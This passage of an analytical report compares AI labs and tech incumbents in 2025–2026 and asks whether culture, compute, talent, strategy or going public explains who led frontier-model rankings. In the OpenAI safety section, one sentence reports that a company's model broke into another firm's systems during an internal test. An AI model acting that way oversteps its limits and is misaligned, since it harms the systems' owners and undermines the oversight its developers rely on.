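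Meta didn't keep that position. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week later, and Meta's next large model, Muse Wonder, came out on 12 October. When Artificial Analysis changed its index at the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, so Muse Wonder can have scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind the leader. Muse Wonder still led one of the nine tests and beat Gemini 4 Carbon on long office projects.

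Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the company began its "ground-up overhaul" fourteen months earlier and rebuilt its software from first principles. It also reports an experiment relevant to the old complaint about Llama 4, comparing each model's scores on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training with its scores on other tasks. The larger version of Muse Wonder did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. Because Meta chose both sets of tasks, the result suggests that the company now takes the problem seriously but doesn't prove that it has solved it.

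Meta's recovery counts against the claim that an incumbent has to change its culture before it can compete, since nobody could have changed the whole company's habits in nine months. A defender of the culture claim can reply that Meta didn't need to, because it put the work in a separate unit staffed with people from other labs. This is roughly Christensen's remedy. If Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson are right about shared assets, the trouble should come later, as Muse becomes part of Facebook and Instagram. An early sign came in December 2025, when The New York Times reported that two senior executives wanted Wang's team to use Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first.

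### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI starting in 2019 and received the right to use its models in return. The agreement also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited how much compute it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI, called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

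Suleyman had an obvious reason to blame the contract for the lack of a leading model, but Microsoft's later behaviour supports his explanation. The two companies renegotiated the deal in autumn 2025, and in November Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Microsoft AI's chief scientist and other core researchers would turn to the new work.

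The team's first models, released in April 2026, handled transcription, voices and images, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models*. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes the reasoning model that followed as medium-sized and claims leading results only "for its weight class". It reached public preview in August, nine months after Suleyman had announced the team. By the same point after Zuckerberg set up his new lab, Meta had the fourth-best model in the world, but Meta had been training large models for years, while Microsoft's contract had kept it from doing so.

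Microsoft doesn't seem to lack conviction, at least in public. "Intelligence is now a function of compute," Suleyman told the company's developers' conference in June, according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). In eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he said Microsoft had to be "truly self-sufficient" and able to train models at the "absolute frontier", though it remained OpenAI's partner. If Microsoft still has no frontier model in two years, with its own chips and no contract preventing it from building one, outsiders will have a much better reason to suspect that the organisation is the problem than they had in 2025.

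### Amazon and the cheaper model

Amazon launched its talking assistant, Alexa, in November 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Mihail Eric, a former Alexa researcher, wrote in 2024 that the company had everything it needed to lead in conversational AI and "dropped the ball". In his account, getting access to internal data could take weeks, and researchers struggled to get suitable chips. Several small teams sometimes worked on the same problem and competed to avoid being absorbed into one another. This is one person's memory of Amazon before 2022, but it closely resembles the later complaints about Google's coding tools, which suggests that such problems are common in large firms.

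Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*, recalled that this followed nearly two years of speculation about whether Amazon would build its own rival to the leading models. A year later, Amazon (2025) promoted the next generation mainly on "price-performance", or how capable a model is for its price.

Amazon also changed who was in charge of AI. Rohit Prasad, who had run Alexa's research, led the AI group from 2023. In December 2025 Amazon put AI models, chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, a longtime head of its data-centre engineering, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI labs. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined when Amazon hired the founders of a start-up, took over research on frontier models.

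That research group released Ergo, a model that customers can download, on 1 December 2026. Amazon tested it on programming tasks that it had taken from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

On those figures, Ergo is cheaper than Opus only when failures are easy to notice and fix. Amazon (2026) gives Ergo's cost as $1.41 per task, so Opus would cost about $14. Per completed task, Ergo costs $2.16 and Opus about $16.50. If each failure also costs *x* in an engineer's time, the expected cost of a task is 1.41 + 0.35*x* with Ergo and 14.10 + 0.15*x* with Opus. Opus becomes cheaper when *x* exceeds about $64, or roughly an hour of an American programmer's time.

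The gap is much wider on longer work. Ergo completed 21% of Amazon's longest tasks, against 60% for Opus 5.5 and 73% for Claude Fable 5.2. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74%, three points more than Opus. A company that had only the public result could easily believe it had caught up. Amazon deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering result on its own tasks. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that an outside ranking of models on agentic tasks placed Ergo fourth among downloadable models but 32nd overall.

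It is hard to say whether Amazon failed to reach the frontier or decided that it didn't need to. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which also rents Amazon's chips, and it sells Claude to its cloud customers. A company in that position gains less from having the best model, and a cheap model that customers can run themselves fills a gap in what it sells. But companies that fall short of the frontier also tend to start emphasising low prices. Amazon hasn't published what its leaders originally asked the Nova team to build, which would help to settle the question.

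### Apple buys from Google

Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would become able to understand what was on the user's screen and act inside apps. In March 2025 it said these features would take longer than planned. That spring, former employees told The Information that Apple's AI group and its main software group had been rivals, and that AI leaders had kept changing their minds about whether to build small models for the phone or one large model in a data centre. The New York Times reported that Apple's chief executive had approved a request in 2023 to double the AI group's chip budget, but that the finance chief then cut the increase by more than half.

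If the two reports are right, Apple suffered from both friction and low conviction, and it is the clearest case of low conviction among the five American incumbents. Apple moved Siri to a different executive in March 2025, and its head of AI stepped down that December. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year.

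Apple's decision looks sensible at that price. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that a single training run for a frontier model can cost up to $400 million. At that cost, Apple's annual payment would cover two or three runs, but none of the staff, experiments or failures. Apple earns its money from devices and needs Siri to work well, but customers are unlikely to care who trained the model.

Apple's delay in delivering the new Siri was a real failure, because the company had advertised features that it couldn't deliver. But its absence from the rankings isn't a failure, because it hasn't tried to build the best general-purpose model. Neither had Microsoft before November 2025. Counting these two firms as incumbents that lost to OpenAI would make the case for culture look stronger than it is.

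### China's incumbents and start-ups

Chinese companies are a second set of cases, with different owners, customers and laws. The incumbents are Alibaba, which runs shopping sites and a cloud business; ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Tencent, which makes games and the messaging app WeChat; and Baidu, a search company. Their best-known challengers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

On 8 December two of these start-ups were ahead of every incumbent. MiniMax's M4 ranked 12th and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 13th, both with 47 points. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was 15th, just ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.4, while Tencent and DeepSeek were outside the top twenty. 虎嗅网 gives no rank for ByteDance or Baidu. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported that in the LMArena users' vote of early September Moonshot was 12th, Zhipu 20th and Alibaba 22nd. Moonshot led Alibaba by only nine points on LMArena's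 scale, which means that voters would prefer its answer to Alibaba's about 51% of the time.

The start-ups were slightly ahead, but there were more of them. Investors backed six well-known Chinese language-model start-ups in 2023, and DeepSeek was a seventh. Two of the seven, Baichuan and 01.AI, later gave up on training the largest general models. If these seven and the four incumbents were all equally capable, start-ups would still take the first two places by chance 38% of the time. The ranking is also unstable. M4 was five days old, and MiniMax's previous model had scored 19, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

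DeepSeek is the hardest case for the claim that culture explains which companies lead. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that anyone there with an idea could use the training chips without asking for approval, which the frustrated researchers at Google Brain would have welcomed. In January 2025 its R1 model briefly made it one of the most admired AI companies in the world. Less than two years later its best-placed model was outside the top twenty, although this was a Flash model, from its cheaper line. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic would each control more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek by the end of 2026, and five times as much as ByteDance's AI team. MiniMax presented M4 as a model built "under compute constraints". Good habits may help a small lab use its chips well, but they don't seem to make up for a gap of that size.

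The index's change of tests in October complicates this evidence. On 2 September Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60, one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. On the new version it scored 32, against the leader's 58. As with Gemini, the older tests may have missed a weakness at long agentic tasks. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July, also before the change.

Baidu's record also challenges the replacement effect. Like Google, Baidu had a search business to protect, but it presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, a few days before Google opened Bard. Baidu still fell behind, for reasons other than reluctance to release a chatbot, and in February 2025 it and Tencent both began offering DeepSeek's model in their own search products.

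ByteDance and Tencent have tried to bring in expertise from outside, as Meta did. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead its Seed research team, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief scientist for AI in December 2025. Alibaba's technical head of Qwen, Lin Junyang, resigned in March 2026 during a reorganisation of the team. Alibaba is nevertheless the leading incumbent, ranking above Tencent. As a hedge, it also bought roughly a third of Moonshot, the leading start-up, in 2024.

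### What the companies that came close had in common

Google and Meta are the only incumbents in either country to get within a few points of first place in 2025 or 2026. The table compares the nine companies on four features that might explain this. Ranks are from the Intelligence Index on 8 December unless the table gives another date.

| Company | Best own model and its rank | Separate AI unit | Founder in control | Spending on its own models | Use of other firms' models |
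|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon, 3rd (18 November) | Yes, but less independent since August | Yes, through votes | High | Little; owns part of Anthropic |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, outside top 10 | Yes, since 2025 | Yes | High | Little |
| Microsoft | MAI Thinking 1, outside top 10 | Yes, since November 2025 | No | Limited by contract until 2025 | Relies on OpenAI |
| Amazon | Ergo, outside top 10 | Yes | No | Unclear | Sells Claude; owns part of Anthropic |
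| Apple | Models based on Gemini; no frontier model of its own | No | No | Low | Buys from Google |
| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max, 15th | Inside the cloud business | Yes, co-founders | High for China | Little; owns part of Moonshot |
| ByteDance | Seed models, not listed | Yes | Yes, through votes | High for China | Little |
| Tencent | HY4, outside top 20 | No | Yes | Unclear | Has used DeepSeek in its products |
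| Baidu | Ernie, not listed | No | Yes | Unclear | Has used DeepSeek in search |

Having a separate AI unit doesn't set apart the two companies that came close, because Microsoft and Amazon each have one too. Google also returned to first place just after it brought DeepMind under tighter control.

Founder control fits the results of all the American companies. Zuckerberg could spend $14.3 billion to hire a new head of AI without fearing that shareholders would remove him, and Brin could return to Google and press for more resources. An ordinary chief executive would have found either much harder. But founders also hold power at all four Chinese incumbents, whose results range from respectable to poor. Export controls limit how many advanced chips those companies can buy, so founder control may help only where companies can get enough chips.

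Heavy spending is probably necessary to lead in frontier AI, but it isn't enough. Microsoft and Amazon are among the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but many of those chips serve cloud customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. As with Google, outsiders don't know how many are left for the companies' own researchers.

In both the United States and China, reliance on other firms' models fits the pattern at least as well as founder control does. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, the three American incumbents that never came close to the frontier, could all get an excellent model from another firm. In China, Tencent and Baidu turned to DeepSeek, while Alibaba mostly used its own models and ranks above Tencent. This reliance was partly a cause of falling behind and partly a result. Microsoft and Amazon made their deals before they had a strong model of their own, which gave them less reason to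 build one, while Apple bought from Google after its own attempt went badly. If the deals came first, strategy is largely the explanation, and a different culture at Microsoft or Amazon might have changed little.

These matches are all weak evidence because so few companies are involved. There are ten ways to choose two companies from the five American incumbents, so a trait that two of them share, but that has nothing to do with their results, has a one in ten chance of matching exactly Google and Meta. Testing four such traits, each independent of the others, gives about a 34% chance of at least one perfect match. If we leave out Microsoft and Apple because they weren't really competing, only Google, Meta and Amazon remain, and the chance of a match for a single irrelevant trait shared by two of them rises to one in three.

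The answer also depends on when the companies are compared, because Meta's and Google's rankings shifted between early September and December even though neither company changed much. In early September, Meta was just behind Anthropic and Google was seventh, which suggested that an incumbent should hire outsiders, put them in a new lab and start again. By December, Google was third and Meta was outside the top ten, which instead favoured Google's approach of keeping its old lab and most of its people.

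## Do independent AI labs avoid these problems?

If disputes over chips, overlapping products and constant reorganisation explain why incumbents fall behind, the companies ahead of them should have less of all three. Anthropic probably does, but OpenAI had plenty of each in 2025 and 2026 and still tied for first place on the Intelligence Index in September.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic make decisions

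At OpenAI, a few people decide which research gets chips. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that senior leaders, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, first divided the chips between research and products. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the journalist Ashlee Vance that December that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ranked about 300 projects every month or two and gave out chips accordingly.

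A researcher who wants a large share of OpenAI's chips therefore has to convince two people, whereas under Google Brain's credit market they had to win over many colleagues one at a time. The drawback is that if Chen and Pachocki misjudge an idea, nobody else at OpenAI is well placed to rescue it.

OpenAI has also kept a large share of its compute for research. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training. Google planned to give just over half of its machine-learning compute to Cloud alone in 2026. OpenAI has many more users to serve now than in 2024, so the difference may have narrowed.

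OpenAI's management has been much less orderly than its ranking of projects. Two Chinese summaries of an August 2026 Financial Times report differ on how often the company reorganised that year. 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* gives the number as nearly five, and 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026) as nearly six. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and had been seen as Altman's deputy, became a part-time adviser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, removed the chief revenue officer after eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. By late August Brockman was running the company day to day, according to a report in The Verge cited in Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026).

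Some details reported about OpenAI resemble accounts of Google. 龙 reports that several executives moved to new or vaguely defined jobs shortly before they left, and one person described executives competing for Altman's attention. The head of data centres left after OpenAI divided the job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it moves unusually fast and is not afraid to change its structure.

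Anthropic's leadership has been far more stable. Its seven co-founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed before selling shares to the public. Trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they can overrule the trustees if the employees agree. Founders also hold senior technical posts. Jared Kaplan, for example, is chief science officer, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service.

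Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent at least a third of his time on the company's culture. He speaks to all staff every two weeks about strategy and whatever is worrying him. Anthropic has said much less about how it divides its chips.

Anthropic may also have less to argue about internally. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. A company that sells mainly one family of models to one kind of customer has fewer teams asking for the same chips. This advantage comes partly from strategy, so a company with five product lines would not get the same benefit by copying Amodei's talks.

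Anthropic's leaders have shown plenty of conviction. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and other infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the total compute commitments, including Google's chips, at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. The company expects revenue to rise well above that rate, but few ordinary boards would have accepted such a bet.

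### OpenAI's "side quests"

During 2025 OpenAI announced a video generator called Sora, a web browser, a hardware device and shopping inside ChatGPT. Alberto's newsletter article *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* reports that Altman compared this to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former staff described mixed-up teams and "unstable compute allocation". Bellack's colleagues joked that Google was a collection of loosely connected start-ups, and that description would have fit OpenAI equally well.

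Inc.'s *OpenAI just killed Sora and it's all Anthropic's fault* cites a Wall Street Journal report from 16 March 2026 that Simo had told staff to drop "side quests" and focus on coding and business customers. Simo called Anthropic's success with businesses "a wake-up call". Eight days after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, whose app was less than six months old and used a lot of compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

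OpenAI kept parts of the other projects. It narrowed its shopping plans to helping people browse products, according to Axios's *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). It planned to combine the browser with ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in one desktop app, and it moved the Sora team to robotics and models that simulate the physical world, as *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes. It did not announce that it was dropping the device.

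The speed of the decision had a downside. Disney staff met with OpenAI on the evening before the announcement to work on a project linked to Sora, and 30 minutes after the meeting ended, they learned that Sora was closing. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull", according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026). Google might have taken months to make the same decision, partly because it would have had to consider its other partners' reactions.

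The dates give only weak support to the idea that independent labs make the same mistakes as incumbents but correct them sooner. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on 9 September, 25 weeks after the report of Simo's instructions. Google's coding push was under way by 21 April, and Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's new model 23 weeks later, on 30 September. Google's success was more limited, because only selected users could try Argon, and its push may have begun well before April. Still, the dates give little sign that the incumbent changed course much more slowly than the start-up.

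### A promised fifth of the compute

OpenAI's safety researchers had similar trouble to Andrew Dai and others outside Google's main training run. In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to a fifth. About half a dozen people told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By the time the report appeared, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety was losing out to attractive products.

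The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would be less than 1% of what it had three years later. OpenAI could hardly have lost its lead by keeping the promise, yet researchers who weren't working on a product still struggled to get chips. A founding mission that includes safety evidently does not prevent such shortages, even at a company with no old business to protect.

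OpenAI has since tied safety work more closely to building models. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reports that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause severe harm, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Combining research and safety could remove a layer of approval, though Holmström's point was that bureaucracy usually exists for a reason. It could also remove someone with the standing to say no, which matters at a company whose model had recently broken into another firm's systems during an internal test.

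The turmoil at OpenAI weakens the argument that Google's organisation caused its slump. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, the same summer it lost senior executives and rearranged its departments. If reorganisations and office politics were enough to ruin a flagship model, they should have ruined one of these. The best reply is that most of the people who left worked on sales, products or safety, and Chen and Pachocki's system for choosing research may have continued undisturbed. If so, a badly run company can still produce good models as long as the group that trains them is well run, and accounts of a firm's general culture are a poor guide to its next release.

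### The start-ups that dropped out

OpenAI and Anthropic are also the survivors of a larger group, and judging start-ups by the survivors alone is known as survivorship bias.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 start-ups and six incumbents try to build a frontier model, and that two start-ups and one incumbent end up in the lead. Most of the leaders are start-ups, even though an incumbent was more than three times as likely to lead as a start-up (about 17% compared with 5%).

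Descriptions of the winners' culture can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of the 40 start-ups, including both winners, devoted nearly all their computing chips to a single model. Anyone who studied only the winners would see that they made a bold bet, but would miss the 18 start-ups that made the same bet and failed. The bet did help in this example, because start-ups that made it had a 10% chance of winning and the others had none. But that was still lower than the average incumbent's chance.

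Anyone asking whether Google should behave more like a start-up has to count these failures as well as the past leaders. The failures don't matter for guessing whether the next leader will be a start-up, because counting past leaders is enough for that.

Three failures involve people who had complained about Google or left it in frustration. Mustafa Suleyman, who accused Google of protecting its revenue, co-founded Inflection in 2022. The company raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, but the company had no obvious way to earn enough to pay for its next model.

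David Luan, who blamed Google Brain's failure to build a GPT-3 on its credit market, left Google to start Adept, which trained models to operate software. Adept raised more than $400 million, but in June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and many of his colleagues. Adept explained that training its own general models would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google because it would not release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. Character released a chatbot that millions of people used. But in August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and rehire both founders, and Character stopped training large models. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up.

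These cases are fairly close to a direct test. The founders escaped the approvals, credits and cautious executives they had objected to, and their companies still could not stay at the frontier. A good culture may have improved their models, but all three companies failed mainly because they lacked the money to keep training new ones.

### SpaceXAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. Now called SpaceXAI, it combines a young lab with a larger company that has another business, and Musk controls both. If layers of approval were the main thing slowing incumbents, SpaceXAI should be among the fastest labs.

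xAI moved quickly in some ways. It built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, and its Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, about two years after the company started. Despite its advantages, Google did not reach first place until four months later.

Half of SpaceXAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, and in March Musk said xAI had not been built properly the first time and was being rebuilt. The company was ahead of Google in August but had no model in the index's top ten by 8 December. One powerful founder can evidently get buildings and chips very quickly, but a lab needs to keep experienced researchers to produce one good model after another.

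Like Google, SpaceX rents chips to a competitor. It provides Anthropic with capacity in two groups of data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, an option that Kan and colleagues criticised Google for not keeping. For now, SpaceX seems to value the income more than the extra research it could do with that capacity. A shared parent company creates this choice even where there is hardly any bureaucracy.

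### Can Anthropic stay fast as it grows?

Anthropic had about 2,500 staff in February 2026 and more than 5,000 by November. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision. The complaint is about safety, and Anthropic could become less cautious without becoming slower.

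Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that losing its culture could harm the business, as Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) reports. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of an actual problem. The filing's figures on revenue per employee are more useful. Measured over the previous twelve months, this rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, which Anthropic attributes partly to its staff's use of Claude. If AI agents do more of the work, a lab may be able to build a very large business before it has enough people to need layers of management like those at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has about 190,000 employees.

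Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% from the previous quarter, which was slow by its standards. Yet Anthropic was alone in first place on the Intelligence Index for most of that quarter. Some Google employees complained of a similar gap between scores and usefulness with Argon, so the problem isn't limited to incumbents.

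Anthropic held its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. Economists have studied how going public affects a company's research. Comparing a firm before and after its offering would mislead, because firms often go public just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private.

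Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this problem by comparing firms that went public with firms that filed to do so and then withdrew. The firms that withdrew might have had worse ideas, so Bernstein also used changes in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. A falling market leads some firms to withdraw, but it should be largely unrelated to how good their later research is compared with others in their field.

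To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 85% of firms complete their offering when the market rises and 65% when it falls, and patents from firms that faced a rising market later receive 8% fewer citations. If the market affects research only by changing whether firms go public, the whole difference must come from the 20% of firms whose plans it changed. Going public must therefore have cut citations at those firms by about 8 ÷ 0.2, or 40%.

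Bernstein found that the quality of companies' own inventions fell by roughly 40% after they went public, according to Stanford GSB (2013), the business school where Bernstein then worked. The study covered nearly 2,000 companies and measured quality by how often later patents cited an invention over the next five years. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), had put the fall at about 50%. Inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave after an offering, according to a summary by Dworin, and more likely to start new companies. If ten inventors in a hundred would have left anyway, an 18% increase means about twelve would leave.

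The firms kept inventing. The draft found no change in the number of patents, which suggests that they moved to safer projects. They also hired new inventors and bought other companies, and purchased patents made up more than a fifth of their portfolios within five years. *Going Public* (2015), a marketing study, similarly predicts that listed firms will innovate more but produce fewer breakthroughs.

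Two of the explanations Bernstein considers could apply to Anthropic. First, inventors who become rich may have less reason to stay or to try something difficult. Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of Anthropic's staff became millionaires on the day of the offering. Second, managers may choose projects that are easy to explain to shareholders, though Anthropic is better protected against this problem. In the 2011 draft, the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela chairs the board, and the founders' special share gives them a majority on most votes.

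Bernstein's estimate applies to firms that would change their plans to go public because of two months of stock market movements, and Anthropic may not be one of them. Patents also capture little of what AI labs discover. Bernstein's result is a reason to watch for more cautious research at Anthropic over the next five years, but nothing that has happened since November can test it. OpenAI has probably put off its own offering until 2027.

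Gwern, an early advocate of scaling, thinks the trouble starts long before a company sells shares. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay prompted by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in 2024, Gwern argues that the culture of start-ups and research groups "mostly only degrades from the peak at their founding". In Gwern's view, OpenAI won with few resources because its researchers had the taste to pick the right idea early, but most of them had since left. Gwern also argues that because everyone knew by then that scaling worked, a company without taste could keep building larger models and reporting higher revenue for years before it missed the next big idea.

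OpenAI led the next major advance when it released o1 in September 2024. It was the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, and other labs soon copied the approach. Gwern could reply that the work behind o1 had begun before the key people left. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-6 Astra, which came out more than two years after Sutskever left. Anthropic produced its longest run of leading models when it was largest and oldest.

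Gwern was right that talented people would move to Anthropic and that it could overtake OpenAI. But his essay leaves little room for a middle case between a healthy OpenAI and one that has already failed without realising it, and he describes the loss of a lead as irreversible. OpenAI has been in that middle position in 2026, behind Anthropic for much of the year and level with it in September. Google, whose research culture is much older than either company's, has lost the lead and regained it.

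## Do talent, computing power, data, money or strategy explain the record better?

Besides culture, AI labs differ in their researchers, number of chips, user data, spending and choice of products. If one of these differences accounts for the rankings by itself, there is little left for culture to explain.

### The departures of 2026

If talent decides which lab leads, a lab should get worse some months after its best researchers leave, and the lab that hires them should get better. Google lost some of its best-known researchers in 2026. Shazeer announced on 18 June that he was going to OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. In *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) remembers DeepMind bragging that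 nobody ever left.

On 5 August Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left to found the start-up Discovery Loop with Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior fellow at Google. Pichai's message to staff mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, who had led Gemini's technical work together, all left Google within seven weeks.

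The timing of the departures weakens the talent explanation. Google's leaders were already worried about Gemini's coding in April, so the departures in June and August can't have caused the problem, though they may have made it harder to fix. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel were also best known for their work on proteins, which has little to do with how well Gemini writes code.

Some earlier departures are more plausible causes. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left earlier in 2026 to start a company. He is an expert in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which labs use heavily in post-training. Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin had left in 2024 to found another start-up. But Google first took the lead the year after they left, so losing them didn't prevent it from leading.

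Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first 84 days after Dean and Vinyals left, so Google could finish a leading model without its three former technical leaders. It may still have needed them to design the model, because Gemini 4 was already in training when Dean and Vinyals left, and all three had probably helped to plan it. A better test will be the first large Gemini model that Google plans entirely without them.

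### How many researchers is Google losing?

A few famous departures could give a misleading picture of a lab with thousands of staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Lab | Hires for each person who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
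|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 12 in the second quarter of 2023; about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from 12 to 2, but this ratio can fall without researchers becoming more likely to leave, because it also depends on how fast a lab is hiring. Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers leave every year. In a year when the lab doubles in size, it hires 11 people for each one who leaves. In a year when it grows by 10%, it hires two.

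This may be why Google's own figures sound much better. Google told Axios that it lost AI staff at a lower rate in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people who were offered an AI job accepted it. Both claims could be consistent with Zeki's figures if Google had slowed its hiring. But Google didn't publish the attrition rates, and the first half of the year ended before Dean and Vinyals left. An attrition rate also counts Shazeer the same as a new graduate, and the acceptance rate leaves out everybody who never applied.

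Zeki found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months specialised in large language models and models that handle images or sound as well as text, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but the number of these specialists would have risen if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left. For every 100 leavers, it would have lost about 19 specialists and hired about 31. DeepMind may still have lost a lot of experience, since a new hire can't immediately replace someone who has trained several generations of Gemini.

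Staff retention doesn't predict success very well either. According to figures from the investment firm SignalFire, published in Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind for most of the following eighteen months. The same report found that engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic almost eleven times as often as in the other direction, but Google still took first place about five months later.

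Talent clearly matters to some extent, because few people have ever trained a frontier model. Anthropic has attracted researchers and produced the longest run of leading models. But good researchers want to join the lab that is winning, so Anthropic's success may partly explain its hiring record.

### Why people left

If researchers left Google because of its bureaucracy, then culture caused the loss of talent, and the two are not rival explanations. If they left because another company's shares were about to rise sharply, Google could have lost them even with an excellent culture. Current and former staff gave Nolan and Axios several reasons for the departures.

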